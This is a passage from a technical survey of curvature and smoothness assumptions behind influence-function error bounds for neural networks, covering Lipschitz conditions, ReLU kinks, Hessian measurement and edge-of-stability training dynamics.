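β = 1.5r² + 1 and M = 3r.

Patel and Varner prove that, for deep linear classifiers, every point has a neighborhood in which the gradient is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant can differ from one neighborhood to the next.

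A stronger condition requires one finite β on each level set, the region where the loss is at most some value s. The condition suits training methods that never increase the loss, because the parameters then stay in the level set where they started. The loss θ⁴ satisfies it, since each of its level sets is a bounded interval. The two-weight network violates it because, for any s above zero, the level set contains the whole curve uv = 1, and the sharpness is unbounded along that curve.

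### Bounding curvature by the gradient

(L₀, L₁)-smoothness lets the curvature grow with the gradient. A loss f satisfies it if constants L₀ and L₁ exist such that, for every θ,

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖.

Researchers introduced the condition to explain why clipping large gradients can speed up training. It covers some losses with no finite β, such as θ⁴, which satisfies it with L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 3.

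The two-weight network violates the condition at minima where one weight is large and the other is small. The gradient is zero everywhere on uv = 1, so the right side is just L₀, while the left side is u² + v², which has no upper bound on that curve. Adding weight decay (an L2 penalty) or requiring equal layer norms does not always restore the condition. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) gives a counterexample for each.

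For weight decay, they use a two-weight network with a smooth activation such as tanh between the weights:

f(u, v) = ½(u tanh v)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

At (u, 0), the gradient has length λu and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is u² + λ. With λ = 0.01, increasing u from 100 to 1,000 raises the gradient's length from 1 to 10 and the eigenvalue from about 10,000 to about a million. The curvature grows as the square of the gradient's length, so no bound linear in that length can hold.

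An example with balanced layers uses two matrices whose product should equal a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 3. Both matrices have norm t, and their product matches the first diagonal entry but leaves the other two at zero. The remaining errors contribute nothing to the gradient, so it is zero for every t, while the curvature grows as t².

A higher power of the gradient does not bound the curvature either. Patel and Varner consider the condition ‖∇²f‖ ≤ C₀ + C₁‖∇f‖^ρ for any fixed ρ ≥ 0. Their first example has four weights and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂w₃w₄)). They set the weights to 1/t, 1, 1 and t log t, so that the product is log t. At t = 1,000, the gradient has length 6.9 and the second derivative in w₁ is about 47,600. At t = 1,000,000, they are 13.8 and about 190 million. The gradient grows like log t and the curvature at least like t, which eventually exceeds any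 power of log t. Patel and Varner extend the result to linear networks of any width with at least four layers.

### Bounding curvature by the loss

Alimisis and colleagues replace the gradient with the gap between the current loss and its lowest possible value, f*:

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(θ) − f*).

They call this (H₀, H₁)-smoothness, and every (L₀, L₁)-smooth loss satisfies it. They prove it for three kinds of network:

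- deep linear networks with strongly balanced layers, meaning that WᵢᵀWᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ for each neighboring pair;
- two-layer networks with smooth activations, cross-entropy loss and weight decay;
- a simple transformer with one attention layer and weight decay.

Without balance or weight decay, the two-weight network is again a counterexample, because its loss is zero along the whole curve of minima.

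Weight decay makes the condition hold, but the constants can grow as λ shrinks. In the tanh example, the loss at (u, 0) is λu²/2 and the curvature is u² + λ, so H₁ must be at least 2/λ, which is 200 for λ = 0.01. The general proof has the same dependence because it bounds each layer's squared norm by 2f/λ. For the two-layer network, the proof's value of H₀ omits a necessary term of order f*/λ, which the transformer version includes. The bound on curvature can therefore be large even at the minimum when λ is small.

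### Polynomial conditions

Recent work bounds the change in the gradient by a polynomial in the size of the weights. Wang and Gu (2025), in *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, call a function polynomially smooth if

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ S · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where S is a polynomial with positive coefficients. Its inputs are the norms of the weight matrices, taking the larger of the two values at θ and θ′ for each matrix. The two-weight network satisfies this with S = 2a² + 2b² + 1, where a and b are the larger absolute values of u and v at the two points.

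Sums, products and compositions of suitable functions keep the property. For example, the change in a product of two functions is at most the size of the first times the change in the second, plus the size of the second times the change in the first, and all of these have polynomial bounds. One can therefore check a large network block by block. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, does this for attention, convolution, layer normalization and batch normalization, and so covers transformers that normalize the input to each block. The normalizations need a small positive constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

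This is the first condition here that holds for realistic architectures without balance or weight decay, but it does not say how large S is. Wang estimates the largest β in a ball around a stationary point, under standard random initialization and some further assumptions. The estimate is of order

(1 + √(rN))^q,

where N is the depth, r is the largest value among the weight matrices of each matrix's smaller dimension, and q is an unspecified constant. With N = 12 and r = 768, this is about 9,400 if q = 2 and about 7 × 10¹⁹ if q = 10.

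Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, work out the polynomial for feed-forward networks with N layers and one output. The activations must grow at most linearly and have Lipschitz values and first derivatives, as tanh, softplus, GELU and SiLU do. The loss must be smooth as a function of the network's output. Their "double polynomial smoothness" bound is

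‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ C(1 + √f(θ)) · P(‖θ‖, ‖θ′‖) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

P is the sum of all terms ‖θ‖ʲ‖θ′‖ᵏ with j + k ≤ 2N − 2. C equals 8dN³ times constants for the inputs, activations and loss, where d is the width of the widest layer.

As θ′ approaches θ, this becomes a bound on the sharpness at θ. The table gives the bound for a width of 100 and a loss near zero, with the other constants set to 1.

| Layers | ‖θ‖ = 1 | ‖θ‖ = 10 |
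|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38,400 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 324,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 4 | 1.4 million | 390 billion |

A norm of 10 is not large, since a single 100-by-100 layer has about that norm under Xavier initialization, a standard way of choosing the starting weights. The bound is also loose for tiny networks. At (1, 1), the sharpness of the two-weight network is 2, while the bound is 629.

### Does weight decay or a norm limit solve the problem?

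People often reply to these counterexamples that real training never reaches such extreme weights. If θ stays in a ball, β and M are finite there.

A hard limit on the norm does guarantee this. Weight decay does too, provided that the penalized loss never rises above its starting value f₀. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² is then at most f₀, so

‖θ‖ ≤ √(2f₀/λ).

This helps with convergence proofs. Mu and Klabjan show that the smallest squared gradient after T steps shrinks as 1/T if the norm stays bounded, while their general guarantee is only 1/T^(1/N). Without an explicit limit, the norm may keep growing. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network with shared weights for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, and the norm was still rising after the loss had leveled off.

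A hard limit can cause a different problem for influence functions, because the influence formula requires a zero gradient. If training ends on the boundary of the ball, the gradient there may not be zero.

Even when the constants are finite, the resulting bound can be useless. If the two-weight network is trained with weight decay λ = 0.01 from near the origin, where the loss is ½, the parameters stay within a radius of 10, which gives β ≈ 151 and M = 30. At the minimum, u = v ≈ 0.995, weight decay makes the Hessian positive definite, but its eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, and the smaller is only 2λ.

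Suppose we remove one of many examples and the leftover gradient g has length 0.001. Taking μ = 0.02 near the minimum, the Newton-step bound is

M‖g‖²/(2μ³) = 30 × 0.001² / (2 × 0.02³) ≈ 1.9.

This is larger than the length of the trained parameter vector, which is 1.4. The bound on the error from assuming no change is 0.05. The actual error of the Newton step is about 0.0000003.

Using the value of M near the solution, about 4.2, lowers the bound only to 0.26. Most of the slack comes from μ, because the bound assumes that the gradient points in the flattest direction, while here it points in the steepest one. A smaller λ makes both problems worse, since the ball grows and μ shrinks. For the same g, reducing λ tenfold raises the bound about 3,000-fold.

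The constants in a ball also grow quickly with depth. In a ball of radius 10, with no penalty term, the largest curvature is about 150 for two weights in a row, at least 109,000 for four, and at least 700 million for eight.

### What these conditions offer an influence bound

Researchers designed the weaker conditions for convergence proofs, where β determines how large a training step can be without increasing the loss. Overestimating β makes the steps smaller than necessary, but the proof still holds. In practice one can tune the step size instead. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the dependence on the norm and the loss but replaced the theoretical constants with a tuned number. Tuning does not work for a guarantee on an influence estimate, because a tuned constant is not a proven bound.

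The conditions also limit the wrong quantity, since they concern β and the Newton-step bound needs M. With only β and μ, the most we know is that the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between μ and β throughout the step. The same derivation as before then gives an error of at most

(β − μ)‖g‖/μ².

This improves on assuming no change only if β < 2μ, which requires the largest curvature to be less than twice the smallest. In the weight decay example, the largest curvature at the minimum is 99 times the smallest. One could extend the polynomial arguments to M for activations with bounded third derivatives, such as tanh, but the result would also grow rapidly with depth and weight size. An upper limit on curvature also doesn't give μ, which is a lower limit.

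The conditions are more useful for the other terms in the theory. The bound on the stability of scores uses β. A finite β for a single example also bounds that example's Hessian, which appears in the gap between the influence function and the Newton step.

The local theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins avoids most of the difficulty for the Newton step itself, because it needs no constants that hold over the whole ball. In the weight decay example, it shows that a minimum lies within about 0.00006 of the Newton estimate, compared with 1.9 for the bound that uses those constants.

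## ReLU and other components without a second derivative

Most of the conditions in the previous section assume smooth activations. ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. When a change in the parameters moves a neuron's input z across zero, the gradient of the loss can jump too. The loss is not β-smooth for any finite β in a region that contains such a jump, because the gradient changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

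The proof of the Newton-step bound adds up the Hessian along the step to find the gradient at the end. If the step crosses kinks, that sum leaves out the jumps. With J as their total, the gradient left over at the estimate is

∇R(θ̂ + s) = ∫₀¹ [∇²R(θ̂ + ts) − H_R] s dt + J.

The Hessian at θ̂ contains no information about J. The Hessian can also differ on the two sides of a kink, and then no finite M exists either.

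For example, let θ̂ = 0 and let the retained loss be ½θ² − 0.1θ + c·max(0, θ − 0.05). The second derivative is 1 on both sides of the kink, so the Newton estimate is 0.1 for every c. The true minimum is at 0.1 for c = 0, 0.06 for c = 0.04, and 0.05 for c = 0.2. In the last case the minimum is at the kink, and adding a small linear term of either sign to the loss does not move it.

### The proof for a single neuron

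Katende (2025) proves in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* that even a network with one neuron can have no global smoothness constant β. The neuron outputs max(0, wx + b), with parameters w and b. The loss on a single example is ½(output − y)², where x and y are both nonzero.

If z < 0, the output stays at 0 under small changes, so the gradient is (0, 0). If z > 0, the gradient is (z − y)·(x, 1). Now start from parameters with z = 0 and move by ε(x, 1) in each direction. The change in the gradient between the two end points, divided by the distance between them, is

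|ε(x² + 1) − y| / (2ε).

This value grows without limit as ε approaches 0. With x = y = 1, it is 49 at ε = 0.01 and 4,999 at ε = 0.0001.

The theorem still allows local smoothness constants. The Hessian is constant and β is x² + 1 while z stays positive, and the loss is flat while z stays negative. In a larger network, an activation region is a set of parameters for which every neuron keeps the same on/off state on every training example. Within a region, a ReLU network behaves like a deep linear network with some connections removed. The loss is then as smooth as the function that compares outputs with labels, although its derivatives still grow with the weights. As Katende points out, training that stays in one region can therefore look stable.

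The proof also needs y ≠ 0, because with y = 0 the neuron makes no error at the kink and the gradient is continuous. In a two-layer network, the jump in the gradient for one example is the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the neuron's outgoing weight, and the length of the input. Examples that the network fits almost perfectly therefore cause almost no jump.

### How many kinks a step can cross

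Each pair of a neuron and a training example has its own boundary in parameter space, so a network with 1,000 neurons and 50,000 examples has 50 million boundaries. If the neurons' inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a step that shifts each input by one millionth crosses about 20 of them.

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves that for almost all parameters and inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves every neuron's state on that input unchanged. But the size of the allowed change depends on the neuron closest to switching, and the theorem gives no minimum size. For a whole training set, the limit depends on the neuron-input pair closest to switching.

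Training can also end exactly on a boundary. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives an example with one hidden neuron and an L2 penalty, where both weights are zero at the minimum. At that point, the penalized loss has a well-behaved Hessian, but the network's output is not twice differentiable. Reaching a minimum therefore does not guarantee any distance from the boundaries, though one can check that distance at the trained parameters.

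Pérez-Corral and colleagues also measured how many neurons switched between consecutive training batches in 18 combinations of model and dataset. In all but one, switching died down earlier than changes in the weights did. But they scaled each curve to its own range, so the comparison does not show how much switching remained. Switching can be substantial over longer intervals. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested a network in which 20% to 25% of the activations changed from one pass through the data to the next, and the share kept rising.

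Theory is more favorable for very wide networks. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018) shows that the wider the network, the less likely a given neuron is to switch between active and inactive for a given example within a fixed number of steps. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) bounds the number of switches in each layer of a deep network near its starting weights. It then derives semi-smoothness, a weaker property than smoothness that allows an extra error term proportional to the size of the weight change. This term matters less as width grows. These results help explain why training works, but they require very wide networks whose weights stay close to initialization.

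### Do the jumps average out?

The training loss averages over many examples, so each jump in its gradient is small. Averaging smooths these jumps into curvature, but the computed Hessian leaves that curvature out.

Suppose the inputs z to a ReLU are spread evenly between −1 and 1 across a large dataset, and a parameter change shifts them all by δ. The average output is then very close to (1 + δ)²/4, which has a second derivative of ½. But the second derivative for each example is 0 wherever it exists, so automatic differentiation returns 0 for the average too.

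*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) distinguishes two Hessians for this reason. The regular Hessian, which automatic differentiation returns, holds every neuron's state fixed. The population Hessian is the second derivative of the loss after averaging over the data. In the example, they differ by ½, the density of inputs at the kink. In a network, each crossing's contribution is also multiplied by the model's error and the outgoing weight, so the curvature missing from the regular Hessian can be positive or negative.

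More data does not reduce this error relative to the shift in the parameters. Removing one of n examples moves the parameters by roughly 1/n. As n grows, there are more boundaries but the step is shorter, so the number of crossings per neuron stays about the same. Each jump shrinks as 1/n, so their total shrinks at the same rate as the parameter shift, whereas the errors in the earlier bounds shrink as 1/n². With only about one crossing per neuron, the average is also a rough guide to any single removal.

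Itin measured the effect in small CIFAR-10 image classifiers by comparing the actual change in loss over a training step with the change predicted from the gradient and the regular Hessian. In a thin ReLU network with about 44,000 parameters, 1.3% to 6.3% of the units switched during a full step. Kinks made the regular Hessian overestimate the curvature along the step by 7% to 12%. At the smaller learning rates, making the step 16 times shorter barely changed this relative error, as expected from missing curvature. With Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the error shrank in proportion to the step size and nearly vanished.

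In a more standard ReLU network with about 176,000 parameters, the regular Hessian overestimated the curvature about fourfold. That result comes from a single run, in which two other curvature measurements contradicted each other. These measurements were also all taken along ordinary training steps, which can be much larger than the parameter shift from removing one example. If the Hessian overestimated curvature by the same factor along that smaller shift, influence estimates would be about four times too small.

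Other algorithms also fail when they treat ReLU's second derivative as zero. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) tests a method that estimates a two-layer network's error on new data during training. The estimates stayed accurate with a version of ReLU whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, but with ReLU itself they fluctuated widely and drifted from the correct values within 50 steps.

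Averaging may not restore a finite M either. *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017) studies training a network on data generated by another network of the same form. For non-smooth activations, its bound on the change in the Hessian near the generating network's weights grows with the square root of the distance from them, apart from sampling error, so moving 100 times closer lowers the bound only tenfold. If the same bound held around a trained model and no gradient jumps remained, the Newton error would scale as ‖s‖^1.5 instead of ‖s‖².

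### The smoothed hinge experiment

Koh and Liang tested whether smoothing a kink after training can rescue the influence estimate. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a kinked loss, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its objective was

0.005‖θ‖² + the average of max(0, 1 − m),

where the margin m is positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident. The second term, the hinge loss, has a kink at m = 1. They chose a misclassified test image at random, retrained without each of its 100 most influential training examples in turn, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the predictions.

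With the derivatives at the kink set to zero, the influence function greatly overestimated the changes. The hinge has no curvature away from its kink, so the Hessian came entirely from the penalty and was 0.01 in every direction. In a trained support vector machine, some examples usually lie at the kink and hold the solution in place, as in the earlier example with c = 0.2, but the Hessian did not include this effect.

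Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights and replaced the hinge, only for the influence calculation, with

t log(1 + e^((1−m)/t)).

The smoothed hinge approaches the hinge as t shrinks. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1, so the sharper version was more accurate even though its derivatives are much larger. The largest second derivative is 1/(4t), which is 250 at t = 0.001 and 2.5 at t = 0.1, and the largest third derivative is 10,000 times greater at t = 0.001 than at t = 0.1. Choosing between the two versions by their error bounds would therefore have selected the less accurate one.

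Koh and Liang suggest smoothing the non-differentiable parts of other models in the same way. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) extends influence functions to networks with ReLU by using smooth approximations. The hinge experiment is limited evidence for deep networks, because its objective is strongly convex and every kink bends upward, while kinks in a deep network can bend either way.

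### Smooth activations and the cost of sharpness

Smooth activations are increasingly common in large models. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as standard in modern large-scale models, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues note that GELU and SiLU are the default in transformers. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SiLU is zσ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Both resemble ReLU but bend gradually where ReLU has a kink.

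Replacing Φ(z) with Φ(az) makes GELU sharper as a grows, and it approaches ReLU:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Largest third derivative |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GELU (a = 1) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GELU with a = 10 | 8.0 | 78 |
| GELU with a = 100 | 80 | 7,800 |
| ReLU | none at 0 | none at 0 |

The second derivative affects β and the third affects M, so M grows faster than β as the smoothing gets sharper. Katende proves that β grows without limit for any sequence of smooth activations that approaches ReLU. A proof for a smoothed network therefore gives no usable constant for the ReLU network.

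Sharp smoothing also makes the Hessian a less reliable estimate. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) shows that as a grows, the activation's second derivative becomes taller and narrower while its integral stays at 1. Fewer neurons then contribute curvature from the activation at a given point, but those that do contribute a lot. Averaging over many examples reduces this noise. In Itin's thin networks, even a Softplus much narrower than the typical change in a neuron's input removed the constant error seen with ReLU.

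Dauphin and colleagues also tested whether the missing curvature matters in practice by penalizing the gradient's length, which requires multiplying the Hessian by the gradient at every training step. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on the ImageNet image dataset. As the penalty increased, the GELU networks improved up to a point, while the ReLU networks got worse. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative made the penalty more effective, and removing GELU's made it less effective. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that depends on the activation's second derivative, whichever activation is used.

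Smoother activations may also make retraining a more consistent standard for judging influence. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) reports that retrained models agreed more closely when the activation function bent more gradually, usually with some loss of accuracy. Some settings beat ReLU on both agreement and accuracy.

### Max-pooling and normalization

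Max-pooling, common in image networks, passes on the largest of several values. When two values tie for largest, a tiny change can switch which one it passes on, and the gradient jumps from one input to the other. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that max-pooling and ReLU both have zero second derivatives away from the points where they switch. At ReLU's switch point, software returns a second derivative of zero only by convention.

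Normalization layers are smooth almost everywhere but cause a different problem. They rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before them by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating this equality shows that the gradient scales as one over the weight norm. Differentiating again shows that the Hessian scales as one over the norm squared, and the Hessian's rate of change as one over the norm cubed. Shrinking the weights tenfold therefore multiplies these three quantities by 10, 100 and 1,000. No finite β or M can hold near zero weights, whereas in the previous section's networks the problem came from large weights.

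Weight decay helped in that case, but here it makes the problem worse by shrinking the weights. With exact scale invariance, the penalized loss has no minimum, because halving the weights leaves the original loss unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. In training, gradient steps increase the norm of the weights while weight decay reduces it, so the norm tends to settle where the two balance.

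Implementations also add a small constant to the variance before dividing. This keeps the derivatives finite, but they can still be very large when the variance is small. A channel that no longer receives gradients keeps shrinking toward such small variances. Itin found such dead channels in 8 of 31 runs of the more standard network.

### What generalized derivatives guarantee

The Clarke subdifferential extends the derivative to functions with kinks. At a given point, it is the set of all limits of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching that point, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, this set is the interval from 0 to 1.

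In *An Inertial Newton Algorithm for Deep Learning*, Castera, Bolte and colleagues (2019) analyze training with ReLU using the Clarke subdifferential, a set of generalized gradients that is never empty if the loss is locally Lipschitz. For standard networks and losses, they prove that their training method converges to points that are stationary in a generalized sense.

Some of those stationary points are spurious, because Clarke subdifferentials do not add up the way gradients do. For example, max(0, θ) − max(0, −θ) equals θ and has slope 1 everywhere. Software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a slope of 0 at θ = 0, so the point looks stationary. Castera and colleagues also note that such losses lack the second-order Taylor approximations that the influence formula depends on.

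Katende proposes applying the same idea to the training update, which maps the parameters before a step to those after it. If the generalized derivative of this map never exceeds ρ, each step multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by at most ρ. The condition requires the update to be locally Lipschitz, so it fails wherever the gradient jumps. It can hold where the gradient is continuous and only the Hessian jumps, as with max(0, θ)² at θ = 0. The generalized second derivative at that point is the interval from 0 to 2, which limits how fast the gradient can change but doesn't provide a single Hessian to invert.

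## Measured curvature around trained networks

An influence estimate needs a stable Hessian only between the trained parameters θ̂ and the retrained ones, so infinite global constants do not rule it out. Sharpness near θ̂ is fairly easy to measure. M is harder to measure because sampling gives only a lower bound.

### Measuring sharpness

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is too many to store. But we can compute the product of H and a vector v without storing H. We take the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiate the result with respect to the parameters θ, which gives Hv. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization for machine learning, explains that this takes the same number of backpropagation passes whatever the size of the network.

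Power iteration uses these products to find the sharpness. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. If the two largest eigenvalues are 20 and 10, each round doubles the ratio of the vector's component along the first eigenvector to its component along the second, so ten rounds increase the ratio about a thousandfold. The estimate vᵀHv approaches the sharpness from below. If the most negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude, the method finds that one instead, unless we first add a constant to every eigenvalue. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) used this method on image classifiers of different sizes and found that sharpness peaked near the size at which a network could just fit its training data.

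The method is hard to use on large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that fast attention code often lacks second derivatives and that finding an eigenvalue can take hundreds of products. They instead measure "critical sharpness", which uses only forward passes, usually five or six. They search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in the direction of the next training update would increase the loss, and report 2/η_c.

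Critical sharpness can be much lower than sharpness. If the loss is quadratic along the update and training uses plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared component along each eigenvector. A gradient with 10% of its squared length in a direction of curvature 200, and the rest in flat directions, gives a critical sharpness of 20.

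### Measuring how fast the Hessian changes

To estimate M along a unit direction d, we compute the Hessian-vector product at θ and again at θ + hd, using the same v and the same data. If v has length 1, then

‖H(θ + hd)v − H(θ)v‖ / h ≤ M.

Power iteration on the difference between the two Hessians finds the v that makes the left side largest. Another check, which takes less computation, compares the actual loss after a step s with the loss predicted from the gradient and Hessian at θ. He et al. use the fact that these differ by at most M‖s‖³/6, so a discrepancy of D means that M is at least 6D/‖s‖³.

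All these measurements give lower bounds on M, because M is the largest rate of change over all pairs of points in a region and all directions. In the two-weight network from earlier, at the minimum (1, 1), the Hessian changes at a rate of 1.4 along (1, −1) and 4.2 along (1, 1). Testing only the first direction would underestimate the local M threefold. In a network with a million parameters, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.001 with any given direction, so random sampling can easily miss the direction of fastest change. It can also miss a narrow region where the curvature jumps, such as a kink that has been smoothed only slightly.

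More searching can raise the lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its search for the largest curvature of a 130-million-parameter model. The results were stable when the search budget changed, but this does not prove that the search found the maximum.

A certificate needs a proof that covers the whole region. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes upper bounds on the Hessian-Lipschitz constant of smooth fully connected networks by combining bounds for each layer, but these bounds are for changes in the input, not in θ.

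Noise can also invalidate the lower bound. Alimisis and colleagues estimated β in language models with 70 to 410 million parameters by dividing the change in the gradient between training steps by the distance moved. The two gradients came from different batches of data, so part of the change comes from the difference between batches rather than from curvature. The estimate fell early in training, roughly in line with the loss. In longer runs of the smallest model, it later rose.

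### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. Gradient descent converges only if a is below 2/η, so convergence puts an upper bound on the curvature. With η = 0.01, the bound is 200. At a = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. At a = 210, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands 10% farther from the minimum.

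Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether neural networks stay below this boundary. In one experiment, they trained a small tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, using all the images at every step. The sharpness rose to 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over longer periods while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks.

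In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after training had reached the edge. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. The curvature that an influence function uses can therefore depend on the learning rate as well as the data and architecture.

Gradient descent could stay below the edge of stability, but only very slowly. Training VGG, a standard image network, with extremely small steps raised its sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and therefore at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

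Sharpness does not always rise much during training. Cohen and colleagues saw a smaller rise in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, as the model became confident. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if the level at which it would stabilize is higher than its starting level.

These results conflict with theories that assume sharpness stays below 2/η during training. Influence functions rest on different assumptions, including a zero gradient. A sharpness of 200 is not a problem for them in itself, but the oscillation can leave a nonzero gradient when training stops. For example, if the parameters are then 0.01 away from the minimum in a direction with curvature 200, the gradient in that direction is 2.

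### Mini-batches, Adam and language models

Most training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which changes where the edge of stability lies. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. They prove that training becomes unstable, meaning it would diverge on a quadratic model of the loss, when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. This can happen even if the sharpness of the full training loss is lower.

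*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured full-loss sharpness and batch sharpness with the threshold 2/η set to 200. With batches of 100 examples, full-loss sharpness settled at about 200, compared with 208 under full-batch gradient descent, and batch sharpness reached about 183. The influence formula uses the Hessian of the full loss, so 2/η is only a rough guide to that Hessian's largest eigenvalue after mini-batch training.

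For the Adam optimizer, 2/η says even less about the ordinary Hessian. Adam rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, and its stability depends on the Hessian after the same rescaling. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, describe earlier experiments in which the rescaled sharpness leveled off while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. Kalra and colleagues derive a threshold for the rescaled sharpness of

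(2/η − γ)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

where γ is the weight decay and ρ is the momentum, which controls how long past gradients affect the update. With η = 0.001, ρ = 0.9 and little weight decay, the threshold is about 38,000.

Hussain and Fang also tested private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. It usually lowered sharpness, although some runs with large learning rates approached or exceeded the ordinary threshold. They caution that private training is slower, so sharpness might have caught up in longer runs.

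Kalra and colleagues extended the measurements to public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Its critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a further stage on selected data. The learning rate was falling during this time, which raises the stability threshold. People usually compute influence at the final checkpoint, which by this measure is sharper than most earlier ones.

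*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers froze the Hessians and simulated further training on the resulting quadratic loss. The simulation diverged because of negative curvature, while real training remained stable. They then added enough curvature to prevent this divergence and tried a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation became unstable near the learning rate used in training, so these models were at the edge of stability. Models were not at the edge when trained with small batches or after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

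A final checkpoint with a low learning rate may therefore be easier to approximate than one from the middle of training. But Cai and colleagues tested whether the simulation diverged, which is a much weaker test than checking whether it predicted the right parameters.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) argues that quadratic approximations do predict pretraining well. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the approximation cannot fall without limit. The two results are compatible, and together they favor the Gauss–Newton matrix over the full Hessian as a model of training. They do not show that the inverse of the Gauss–Newton matrix gives the right influence scores.

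### How the third derivative keeps training stable

On a quadratic loss, training above the threshold would diverge. In a network, the curvature falls as the oscillation grows, which requires M > 0. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains how this happens when one eigenvalue reaches the threshold.

Let S be the sharpness and u the unit vector in the sharpest direction. For a small movement in θ, the change in S is uᵀ(change in H)u. The gradient of S is therefore the third derivative of the loss applied twice to u:

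∇S = ∇³L(u, u).

The Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, so ‖∇S‖ is at most M.

Let x be the displacement along u and y the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. In a simplified form of their analysis, one training step gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x and y → y + η(p − qx²/2),

where p = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and q = ‖∇S‖². The term −qx²/2 comes from the third derivative.

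With η = 0.01, p = 2 and q = 400, the sharpness rises by 0.02 per step while x is tiny. Once the sharpness passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows. When x exceeds √(2p/q) = 0.1, the third-derivative term outweighs p and the sharpness starts to fall. At x = 0.2, it falls by 0.06 per step. Eventually it drops below 200, x shrinks, and the cycle begins again. If M were zero, q would be zero too and nothing would stop x from growing.

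Damian and colleagues found that a fuller version of these equations accurately predicted real training runs of small image networks and a two-layer transformer. Their proof requires bounds on the third derivative and on how fast it changes, but only near the training path. The second bound often failed for a ResNet and for logistic loss, so they developed a more general version for those cases. Training was also more chaotic when several eigenvalues reached the threshold.

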